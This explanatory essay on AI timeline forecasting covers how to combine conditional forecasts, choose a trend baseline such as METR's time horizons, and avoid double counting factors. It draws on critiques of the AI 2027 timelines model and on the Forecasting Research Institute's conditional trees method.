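# Weighing the factors that hasten or delay an AI timeline forecast, and how to avoid counting them twice

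## What an AI timeline forecast is and how a factor moves it

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of capability, called a milestone. Research institutes, AI companies, prediction markets and individual writers all publish such forecasts, and the milestone varies between them. It may be a system that writes software without human help, one that can do all of AI research, or one that outperforms professionals in every office job. Many forecasters call the broader milestones artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they do not all define it the same way.

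Forecasters usually begin with a baseline, the forecast they hold before any adjustment, which in most cases extends a past trend. They then adjust it for factors, which are events or conditions that would make the milestone arrive earlier or later, such as a fall in investment, a new chip factory or a law that restricts large training runs. For example, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) ran two models of AI progress, then gave an "all-things-considered" forecast that also accounted for geopolitics and macroeconomics. Because factors often share causes, and the baseline may already reflect some factors, a forecaster can move the date twice for the same reason without noticing.

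### A distribution over dates

A complete forecast is a probability distribution. For every date t, it gives P(T ≤ t), the probability that the milestone's arrival date, T, falls on or before t. The median is the date at which this probability reaches 50%. It can differ from the mode, which is the most likely single year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

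The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive any number of years from now, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side. In *Timelines Forecast*, one model from May 2025 gave the forecaster Eli Lifland a median of 2029 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. The interval extends three years before the median and 23 years after it. The previous month's version had given a median of 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2039. The median moved two years later and the upper end of the interval moved 13 years later, so anyone who followed only the medians would have missed most of the change.

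Some of the probability may go to the event never happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert puts the probability at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

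The panel's median of 2050 is conditional and should be quoted with its "if". Multiplying by the condition's probability of 0.8 gives about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). On a straight line between the published points, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. These products are approximate, because the institute reports medians across experts, and medians do not multiply exactly. A panel median is also not a shared opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions the panel had been asked, the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each made up roughly half of the variation.

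### How the milestone changes the answer

Two forecasts with different dates may be about different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. They range from the development of a system with particular capabilities, through its first effects in the physical world, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

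The panel's figures look very far from the AI Futures Project's, published in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

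A good part of the gap of more than twenty years between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from their definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. It also has to be on the market and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. A SAR has to master only one occupation, and its owner could keep it in-house and pay any price to run it. A person could therefore consistently expect a SAR in 2027 and the panel's AGI much later.

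That does not fully explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a harder performance test than the panel's, yet the panel's figures come to only about 20% by 2039. The two milestones also differ in price, commercial release and the time panellists need to agree, but these would hardly account for a decade. The rest must come from other differences: the forecasters are different people, the panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures forecast, and the panel's question had no condition about slowdowns.

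Comparing forecasts that the same people made on the same day isolates the effect of the definition. In the November update, the authors thought a SAR was more likely than not in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance by the end of that year. TED-AI would have the skills of a SAR and many others, so none of them could give it higher odds than a SAR without contradicting themselves.

Surveys can produce much larger gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Even when the definition stays the same, how a question is framed can shift the estimates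 by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement among forecasters, which fits the comparison above.

### Conditional forecasts and the law of total probability

Once the milestone is fixed, forecasters account for a factor through conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated event happens or a stated condition is met. The 2027 date for a SAR and the panel's 2050 date are both conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to produce more of them, because a decision-maker can learn little from a probability alone about what a particular course of action would change.

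To get from conditional forecasts to an overall one, a forecaster needs the law of total probability. Write F for the factor:

P(T ≤ t) = P(T ≤ t | F) P(F) + P(T ≤ t | not F) P(not F)

The vertical bar means "if". The formula averages two forecasts, one for the world in which F happens and one for the world in which it does not, weighting each by the probability of that world.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

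A forecaster thinks that the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if funding for AI falls, and a 60% chance if it does not. She puts the chance of a fall at 25%. Her overall forecast is then

0.30 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.075 + 0.45 = 0.525, or 52.5%.

In this example, the forecast would be 60% if funding were safe and 30 percentage points lower if funding fell. A fall has a one-in-four chance of happening, so the risk of it lowers the forecast by only 7.5 points from 60%. A common mistake is to subtract the full 30 points.

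The 52.5% also already includes the risk that funding will fall. If funding falls, she should lower her forecast to 30%, a drop of 22.5 points, and if it doesn't, she should raise it to 60%, a rise of 7.5 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, since 0.25 × 22.5 equals 0.75 × 7.5. So the possibility of a fall gives her no reason to go below 52.5%. To change her forecast, she needs news that makes a fall more or less likely, or a reason to revise the 30% or the 60%.

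The panel's 40% by 2050 follows from the same formula, with F as agreement before 2100. The second term is zero because a panel that has not agreed by 2100 has not agreed by 2050 either.

### Dependence and overlap

It is easy to adjust a forecast for one factor but hard to adjust it for half a dozen. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for using quantitative models, because it is hard to combine so many considerations into one overall view without them. Two relations between factors cause most of the difficulty, and they are easy to confuse.

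Two factors are dependent if learning that one has occurred changes the probability of the other. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that AI funding has a 25% chance of falling. Chip makers have a 50% chance of cutting back their planned factories if funding falls and a 10% chance if it does not, so their overall chance of cutting back is 20%. The probability of both events is 0.25 × 0.50, or 12.5%. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies 0.25 by 0.20 and gets 5%, less than half the correct probability.

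Two factors overlap if, once both have occurred, they act through the same channel, so that their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Independent factors can overlap. For example, an earthquake at a chip plant and a court order that blocks a power line have no common cause, and learning of one doesn't make the other more or less likely. But both limit the computing power that AI companies can run. If each alone would delay the milestone by a year, the two together might delay it by only fifteen months, because companies with fewer chips need less electricity.

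### Causes and evidence

More chips and a higher benchmark score can both lead a forecaster to pick an earlier date, but for different reasons. Chips are a cause of progress, since an AI company with twice as many would probably have its next models sooner. A benchmark score is evidence of how capable models already are. Erasing it from the record would leave the models just as capable and change only what the forecaster knows about them.

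How far evidence should move the date depends on how closely it tracks the milestone, and forecasters disagree about this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can hold long timelines without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, if they think the scores mean less. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

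The same doubt applies to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, expressed as the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation organisation METR measures it on test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. He finds that real tasks are messier than the test tasks and that the horizons on them are far shorter. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, a jump in the measured horizon should move the forecast date less than many forecasters have moved it.

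An event can also be both a cause and evidence. A fall in funding delays the milestone because it means fewer chips. It may also mean that investors have seen disappointing results, in which case the milestone was already further off than it seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts, in which people ask what will happen if an event occurs when they want to know what the event would cause.

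In the funding example, suppose that 20 of the 30 points between the two conditional forecasts come from the lost money and 10 from what the loss reveals. The formula for the overall forecast still uses the full 30 points. But the split matters to a government considering replacing the money, because its grant would raise the 30% only to 50%.

### Where double counting enters

Double counting means letting one cause or one piece of evidence move the forecast more than once. It can push the date too far in either direction. It can also leave the date roughly unchanged but make the forecaster too sure of it, when several reasons that seem to agree are really one. Double counting enters in three places.

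The baseline may already include the factor a forecaster is adjusting for. For example, one model in the November update, with a median of February 2027 for a SAR, already accounts for automated research speeding up further research. Anyone who starts from that date and moves it earlier "because AI now helps to build AI" has counted that speedup twice.

A forecaster can double count between two factors by listing one cause under two names, or by adding up effects that pass through the same channel. For example, if chip orders are weak because investment fell, someone who adds a year of delay for lower investment and another year for weaker orders has added two years for one shortage.

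Two pieces of evidence, whether findings or opinions, may come from a single observation. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 after reading the same METR report on Anthropic. A reader who moves the forecast date once for the report and again for each of those forecasters has counted the report several times.

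## Choosing a baseline and finding out what it already contains

To avoid adjusting a baseline for something it already includes, a forecaster has to know what went into it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the milestone and decide what measurement would show that it has arrived.
2. Choose a trend that leads towards the milestone, and a window, which is the stretch of past years over which to measure the trend.
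3. List what drove the trend during the window (spending, computing power, the number of researchers, new methods) and how fast each driver grew.
4. Move the date only where a driver will probably grow faster or slower than it did in the window, or where something new will start to act.

Extending a trend line assumes that its causes will continue at the same pace, so the third step is to list those causes. This step is easy to skip because a forecaster can extend the line without knowing what produced it. But if she skips it, she cannot tell which of her reasons for moving the date are already reflected in the line.

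### Growth that the trend already contains

If investment grew fast throughout the window, that growth accounts for part of the trend's slope, and extending the trend assumes that the growth will continue. Investment growth is then a reason to shorten the forecast only if the forecaster expects it to be faster than before. If she expects it to be slower, she should lengthen the forecast, even if the growth is still fast by ordinary standards.

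Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

Over the window, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 6 months. The milestone is six doublings away, so the baseline is 36 months. Spending on computing power quadrupled every year, and the forecaster attributes half of the progress to that growth.

- If spending keeps quadrupling every year, the forecast stays at 36 months.
- If spending only doubles every year, that half of the progress runs at half speed. Progress as a whole runs at 75% of its old rate, each doubling takes 8 months and the forecast lengthens to 48 months.
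- If spending grows eightfold every year, that half runs at one and a half times its old speed. Each doubling takes 4.8 months and the forecast shortens to about 29 months.

In the second case spending still sets a new record every year. A forecaster who reacted to the records would shorten a forecast that she ought to lengthen by a year. (The example leaves the other half of the progress alone. In practice researchers also need computing power to find better methods, so the delay would probably be longer.)

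A driver absent from the window is simpler to handle. If no law restricted large training runs during those years, the trend contains no effect from such a law, and the forecaster can count the whole effect of a new one. AI's own help with research is harder to handle because it began partway through most windows, so she should count only the help beyond what researchers were already getting.

### How the window changes the date

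Many forecasters use METR's time horizon as their trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) redid the estimate with 228 test tasks instead of 170 and gave doubling times for three starting dates.

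The last two columns of the table use the new tasks to extend each trend. They start from METR's estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success. A month of work is counted as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Window starts | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time until month-long tasks | Time until year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
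| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 2.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

All three rows end with the same models. The choice of starting date alone moves the predicted arrival of year-long tasks by two and a half years, before the forecaster has considered any factors. The gap is wider for more distant milestones, so the starting date matters most for the most demanding ones.

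The choice of test tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no company had released a better model in the meantime. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Because the drop to 131 days came from the change in tasks, it isn't evidence that AI progress had sped up.

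To choose between windows, the forecaster has to ask what drove growth in each one and whether that cause will last. In the AI Futures Project's model update of December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo attributed the fast growth since 2024 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of the computing power spent on training, so companies could increase it much faster than the total, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up most of the total. Kokotajlo therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average, and the LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted the same for 2026 or 2027.

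If that explanation is right, the 2024 window contains a boost that will run out, so anyone extrapolating from that window should lengthen the forecast somewhat. Shortening it instead "because reinforcement learning works so well" would count the boost twice. With the 2019 window, shortening the forecast for that reason would be partly legitimate, because most of those years came before the boost.

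A longer window can make the forecast too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the researcher's software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. Over a full year, the 89-day doubling time would have given about 93 hours. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure, so a forecaster can no longer count on the next few data points to show which window was right. She can run the forecast with more than one window and weight each result by the chance that the drivers of that trend will last.

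### How the AI 2027 timelines model worked

Even when forecasters publish their code, it can be hard to see what a baseline contains. The timelines model behind the AI 2027 scenario, released in April 2025, led to a long dispute on this point. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's trend until it reached a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code and set out how it worked:

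1. The model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and, as a central estimate, a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Each forecaster chose the horizon that would amount to a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work and Eli Lifland chose ten years.
3. The model gave substantial weight (45%, according to its authors) to a superexponential trend, meaning one that grows faster than exponentially. Each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Most of the remaining weight went to an exponential trend, with a constant doubling time.
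4. From these figures the model calculated a base time, the number of months needed to reach the chosen horizon if research kept its 2024 pace. It added a few months for the system to become cheap.
5. The model then shortened the base time because AI would speed up research. The speed of algorithmic research rose from 1.1 times normal at the start to, in Lifland's estimate, 8.5 times normal when the superhuman coder arrived. The model averaged this with the contribution of computing power, which it left unchanged, and advanced day by day until it had covered the base time.

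The following table works through these steps with Lifland's central estimates, leaving out the extra months for cost.

| Trend | Base time | After research speed-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 38 months |
| Superexponential: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 37 months | 19 months |

The superexponential term and the research speed-ups each roughly halve the wait, and together they cut it to about a quarter. The AI Futures Project's dates for the right-hand column are September 2028 and January 2027, about 41 and 21 months after publication. These are consistent with the column's figures once you add back the months for cost.

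### Which criticisms of the model hold

titotal's first complaint about the speed-ups concerned a label. The case that the authors called exponential was not exponential in calendar time, because the model applied the research speed-ups to it as well. A reader who took the exponential date for a plain extension of METR's trend might therefore have added the speed-ups a second time. The authors accepted that the label could mislead and amended their write-up.

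The model's other version had a similar problem. Its authors shortened the doubling time to about three months at a later starting point, partly because growth might have been superexponential until then. As titotal noticed, they also used the shorter figure in the exponential case, where by definition the doubling time should not have changed. The authors agreed that this was not ideal.

titotal also ran the model backwards, since a formula for how AI speeds up research should give sensible speeds for past years. By this formula, progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The authors traced the mismatch to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had algorithmic research running at 3.06 times its normal speed, where Lifland had intended 1.87 times. Correcting this one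 error moved the median nine months later. The criticism holds in full, and the authors could have found the error themselves by running the model backwards before they published it.

#### One acceleration, two terms

A commenter on the dispute objected that the model may have counted the same effect twice. One reason given for the superexponential trend was that METR's doubling time had fallen to 3.5 months in 2024–2025, from seven months over the longer period. But the model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research. The commenter argued that this speed-up could explain the shorter doubling time by itself, so the same observation could not also justify a second term.

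Lifland replied, correctly, that the two terms describe separate processes. The research speed-ups concern how fast researchers work, while the superexponential term concerns the tasks themselves. The authors argue that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes more of the same skill at planning and correcting mistakes. They add that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Either process could occur without the other, so a model can include both without double counting.

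The commenter was still right about the evidence. In the code as published, the implied 66% rise in research speed since 2022 would have accounted for much of the doubling in pace that METR observed, leaving little for a second term to explain. The bug fix weakens this objection, because the corrected model attributes at most a 10% rise in research speed to AI. Most of the acceleration then needs another explanation, and reinforcement learning is at least as good a candidate as a superexponential trend. By December, Kokotajlo had come to lean towards reinforcement learning, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where he had no reason to expect a superexponential trend.

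The model's starting doubling time also reflected part of the acceleration, since its 4.5 months lies between METR's long-run seven months and its recent 3.5. Using the speed-up again as an argument for still faster growth made the forecast look better supported than it was. The authors have since said that the recent data are not strong evidence for a superexponential trend and that they rely more on their arguments about tasks. This removes the double counting, but the superexponential term, which halves the wait, now rests mostly on argument, and they give it more weight than they did in April.

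#### The 10% figure

When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for any number of doublings has a ceiling. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the sum is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On the superexponential trend, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. titotal pointed out that the model would still predict a superhuman coder on schedule if the starting horizon were one nanosecond. The forecasters replied that a much lower horizon should come with a longer first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on what AI can already do. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't make the forecast any less dependent on the 10% figure. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the base time on the exponential trend but fewer than eight on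 the superexponential trend.

The April model fixed one of its most influential numbers at 10% in every superexponential simulation. titotal objected, and Lifland gave the number a range in his May update.

#### Leaving factors out

titotal's broadest objection was that the model had too many parts for the data. METR's chart had 11 data points at the time, and the model had at least nine adjustable numbers. To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit the past. METR's plain exponential reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A curve that treated growth since 2024 as the new normal reached them in mid-2027 and mid-2029. One curve levelled off and never reached either.

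The forecasters liked this exercise and agreed with its conclusion, but they defended estimating every factor that might matter. They argued that there isn't enough evidence to forecast from data alone, and that anyone who leaves a factor out of the model still has to allow for it afterwards by intuition, using a number nobody else can inspect. If the guess is in the model, critics can at least challenge it, as titotal did.

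They are right that leaving a factor out is itself an assumption. Omitting AI's help with research assumes that researchers will get the same amount of help in future as they got, on average, during the window. But adding a guess to a model adds no information to the 11 data points. A guessed factor should therefore widen the distribution as well as move its median, which the fixed 10% did not do.

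Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, together moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### How the December 2025 model lengthened the forecast

The AI Futures Project replaced both versions with a new model in December 2025. The new model still starts from METR's trend, but the time horizon now grows with effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, so the horizon grows more slowly if companies add computing power more slowly. The model also projects the growth of the research workforce, so a forecaster can see and change its assumptions about these drivers.

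With Lifland's central estimates, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder. That is more than three years later than the old model's exponential case and about five years later than its superexponential case. The project breaks the five years down as follows:

- About two years come from smaller research speed-ups before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had overlooked that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. It had also assumed too much help from early AI systems, and the bug accounted for half of that excess.
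- About one year comes from projecting slower growth in computing power and in the workforce.
- About one year comes from modelling the computing power that experiments need, which extra AI labour cannot replace.
- About one year comes from revised estimates, and over half of this reflects slower growth in the 80% time horizon than the authors had expected.

Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model, and little from new data. The second item also matters to anyone who uses the new date as a baseline, because that date already allows for slower growth in computing power. Moving it even later because chips or electricity are running short would count the shortage twice, unless the shortage is worse than the project assumed.

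The trend's shape and window still strongly affect the new model's forecasts. Kokotajlo tested their effect on the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder, the project's new headline milestone, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one, while keeping his other estimates fixed, delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the roughly four-month doubling time seen since 2024 gave 2030.

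Lifland then adjusted the model's result for what it leaves out, moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. The main reasons were possible shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar allowance for mistakes with the April model, and the corrections showed it was justified. This time he made the allowance smaller because the new model was better tested. He was right to reduce it, because once a mistake is corrected, the baseline includes the correction, and keeping the full margin for error would count it twice.

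The smaller early speed-ups soon looked too low. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi places this several months ahead of even the AI 2027 scenario.

### Questions to put to a baseline

- What level on the trend counts as the milestone, and how far does the date move if that level is ten times higher?
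- When does the window start, and what date would a window starting a year or two earlier or later give?
- What grew during the window, how fast, and can it keep growing at that rate until the forecast date?
- Does the baseline already include AI's help with research, a slowdown in computing power or a margin for unknown errors?
- Does any one observation both set the starting pace and serve as an argument for a faster pace later?
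- If the forecaster runs the model backwards, does it give roughly what happened?

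## Listing the factors that could hasten or delay the date

Once a forecaster knows what her baseline contains, she can list what would make the milestone arrive earlier or later than the baseline predicts. Most people start with short notes such as "chip shortage", "regulation" or "AI keeps getting better at coding". These are too vague to put a probability on, two of them may describe the same problem, and some are not factors at all.

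### How to write an entry

1. Turn the note into an event with a date and a test, so that anyone could later check whether it happened. "Regulation" might become "by the end of 2028, a law in force in the United States limits the computing power of a training run". The date matters because a law passed in 2035 can't delay a milestone that would have arrived in 2031.
2. Name the channel through which the event would speed up or slow down AI development. Most events act through computing power, research labour (human or AI), training data, or permission to train and release models.
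3. Mark the entry as a cause, as evidence or as both.
4. If the note changes what counts as the milestone, take it off the list and put it in the definition.
5. Merge entries that share a channel.

The following table applies the first four steps to some invented notes.

| Note | Entry | Channel | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI boom could end" | The four largest cloud companies spend less on data centres in 2028 than in 2027 | Computing power | Cause and evidence |
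| "Not enough chips" | Chip makers deliver less than three-quarters of the AI chips ordered for 2028 | Computing power | Cause |
| "Not enough electricity" | At the end of 2028, a quarter of planned data centres are a year late because they have no grid connection | Computing power | Cause |
| "Governments will step in" | By the end of 2028, a US law limits the computing power of a training run | Permission to train | Cause |
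| "Models keep surprising people" | By the end of 2027, a model completes month-long tasks at 80% success | None | Evidence |
| "It won't need to do physical work" | None (this belongs in the definition) | None | Definition |

The first three entries share a channel, so the forecaster merges them into one entry, "at the end of 2028, the leading AI companies have less than half the computing power that the baseline assumes". She keeps the three events on her worksheet as reasons why this might happen and uses them to estimate its probability, but she estimates only once how far a shortage of that size would move the date. An event that acts through two channels, such as a war that cuts off chips and takes researchers away from their work, appears under both but has a single probability.

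Events that resolve early are especially useful, because the forecaster can correct her forecast sooner. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write groups of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is coming.

### What published lists contain

Forecasters rarely sort their published reasons this way. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that AGI could arrive by 2030, then published reasons to expect it later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave four reasons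 to expect an Automated Coder earlier.

| List | Causes | Evidence | Changes to the definition or the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, reasons for earlier arrival | More investment in research; AI that automates parts of research | Scaling up kept working; some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters had predicted | A lower bar for transformative AI; two changes to the assumed training method; a corrected figure for computing power per dollar |
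| 80,000 Hours, case for arrival by 2030 | Larger models; training in reasoning; longer thinking time; software that lets models carry out multi-step tasks | Rising test scores | None |
| 80,000 Hours, case for later arrival | Bottlenecks; a recession, pandemic or great-power war | Markets, governments and some experts don't behave as if AGI were close | Doubt that scaling up is enough |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | None | Results from new models | New test tasks; a shorter assumed doubling time; a lower threshold for the Automated Coder |

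#### Cotra's seven reasons

The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's original forecast, a date in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Her list of reasons is still useful because she explained how they were connected.

She ranked seven reasons roughly by importance, and the top three come from one idea. She had pictured transformative AI as a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because a tenfold speed-up would turn ten more years of work on an AI scientist into one. Such a system might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so it might not need the expensive training on long tasks that she had assumed. She therefore gave more weight to simply making language models larger. A reader who moved the date separately for all three reasons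 would be counting one idea three times. If the reader's own milestone was already the automation of most AI research, the idea should hardly move the date.

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% two years later, which roughly triples the odds. She took this to mean that what she had seen and worked out in that time was three times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. But much of the change came from her own rethinking rather than from events, so another forecaster should not triple their odds because of the same two years of news.

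Another of the seven reasons was that Cotra had underestimated the computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the rate she projected, a doubling every 2.5 years, that is about eight years of hardware progress. Correcting the mistake shortens the forecast by less than eight years, because spending and methods were improving too. The correction belongs in the baseline, since it gives no reason to expect hardware to improve faster.

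#### One slowdown on two lists

The four drivers in the 80,000 Hours case for 2030 all depend on computing power and research labour. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and better methods made each unit about three times as effective. In the case for early arrival, this growth runs into limits around 2030, and the same limits are one of the main reasons for expecting later arrival. "Inputs will keep growing until about 2030" and "bottlenecks will appear by 2030" therefore describe the same curve, and the list needs only one entry for both.

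80,000 Hours also thinks a recession, pandemic or war could bring on a bottleneck sooner. These events therefore go under the same entry, as reasons growth might stop early. The three pieces of evidence on that list also overlap, because investors and officials take some of their views about AI from the experts. Together, the three should count for less than three independent pieces of evidence would.

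The doubt about scaling up has no date and no test. If existing methods can't reach AGI, that is already true today and doesn't depend on a future event. The forecaster should treat it as a doubt about whether the baseline leads to the milestone. An older post, *Updating my AI timelines*, mixes events with this kind of doubt. It would lean towards transformative AI before 2039 if it didn't allow for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being "fundamentally wrong". The delays and catastrophes are events, but the 15% is a margin for error, which a baseline may already include.

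#### Four reasons without a cause

None of the four reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues give for an earlier date is a cause of faster AI progress. They switched to METR's newer test tasks and added results from new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), which they say was partly because of the first two changes. Their model can use the same data to estimate both the trend's current level and how fast it is rising, but a reader who counts these three changes as separate arguments will overestimate the support for an earlier date.

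Only Kokotajlo gives the fourth reason. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, this explains at most about six months of the roughly year and a half by which his median moved. The second reason already includes the model's measured horizon, so lowering the threshold as well is justified only if he saw something in the model that its horizon doesn't capture. He may have, since the horizon comes from test tasks and he could also watch the model do real work.

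### The conditional trees study

A forecaster who lists factors alone will include only those that occur to her. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to collect factors from other people. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked which future events would most change people's forecasts of human extinction caused by AI before 2100. A timeline forecaster can use the same method by replacing that outcome with "the milestone arrives by 2030".

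The researchers interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and their own networks. Of these experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the researchers chose three superforecasters who put it below 10%. Each interview took about an hour:

1. The interviewer explained the method and asked for the participant's probability of extinction.
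2. The participant suggested events that would change this probability, usually at three successive dates. The researchers had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit people who expected fast progress, so they began to let participants choose the dates.
3. The participant picked two to five events, each at least 10% likely, in some cases on the assumption that an earlier event had happened.
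4. For each event, the participant gave a new probability of extinction if it occurred.

The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the forecast changes if an event does or doesn't happen. The team then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise tests. For example, one participant's worry about AI systems restricting people's lives became a question that would be answered yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or met one of several similar conditions. The question writers looked for ways a test could give the wrong answer, and adjusted thresholds that made an event almost certain or almost impossible.

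Many of the 75 questions overlapped. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and stand-ins for the experts ranked them too. The researchers used these scores to choose a shortlist of 13, which also included two picked at random from the low-scoring questions and two popular ones from forecasting websites. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, while 11 experts answered three or six each.

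#### How value of information ranks the entries

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. Their main version gives the share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. With C for the event and U for the outcome, it is

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))] / H(P(U)).

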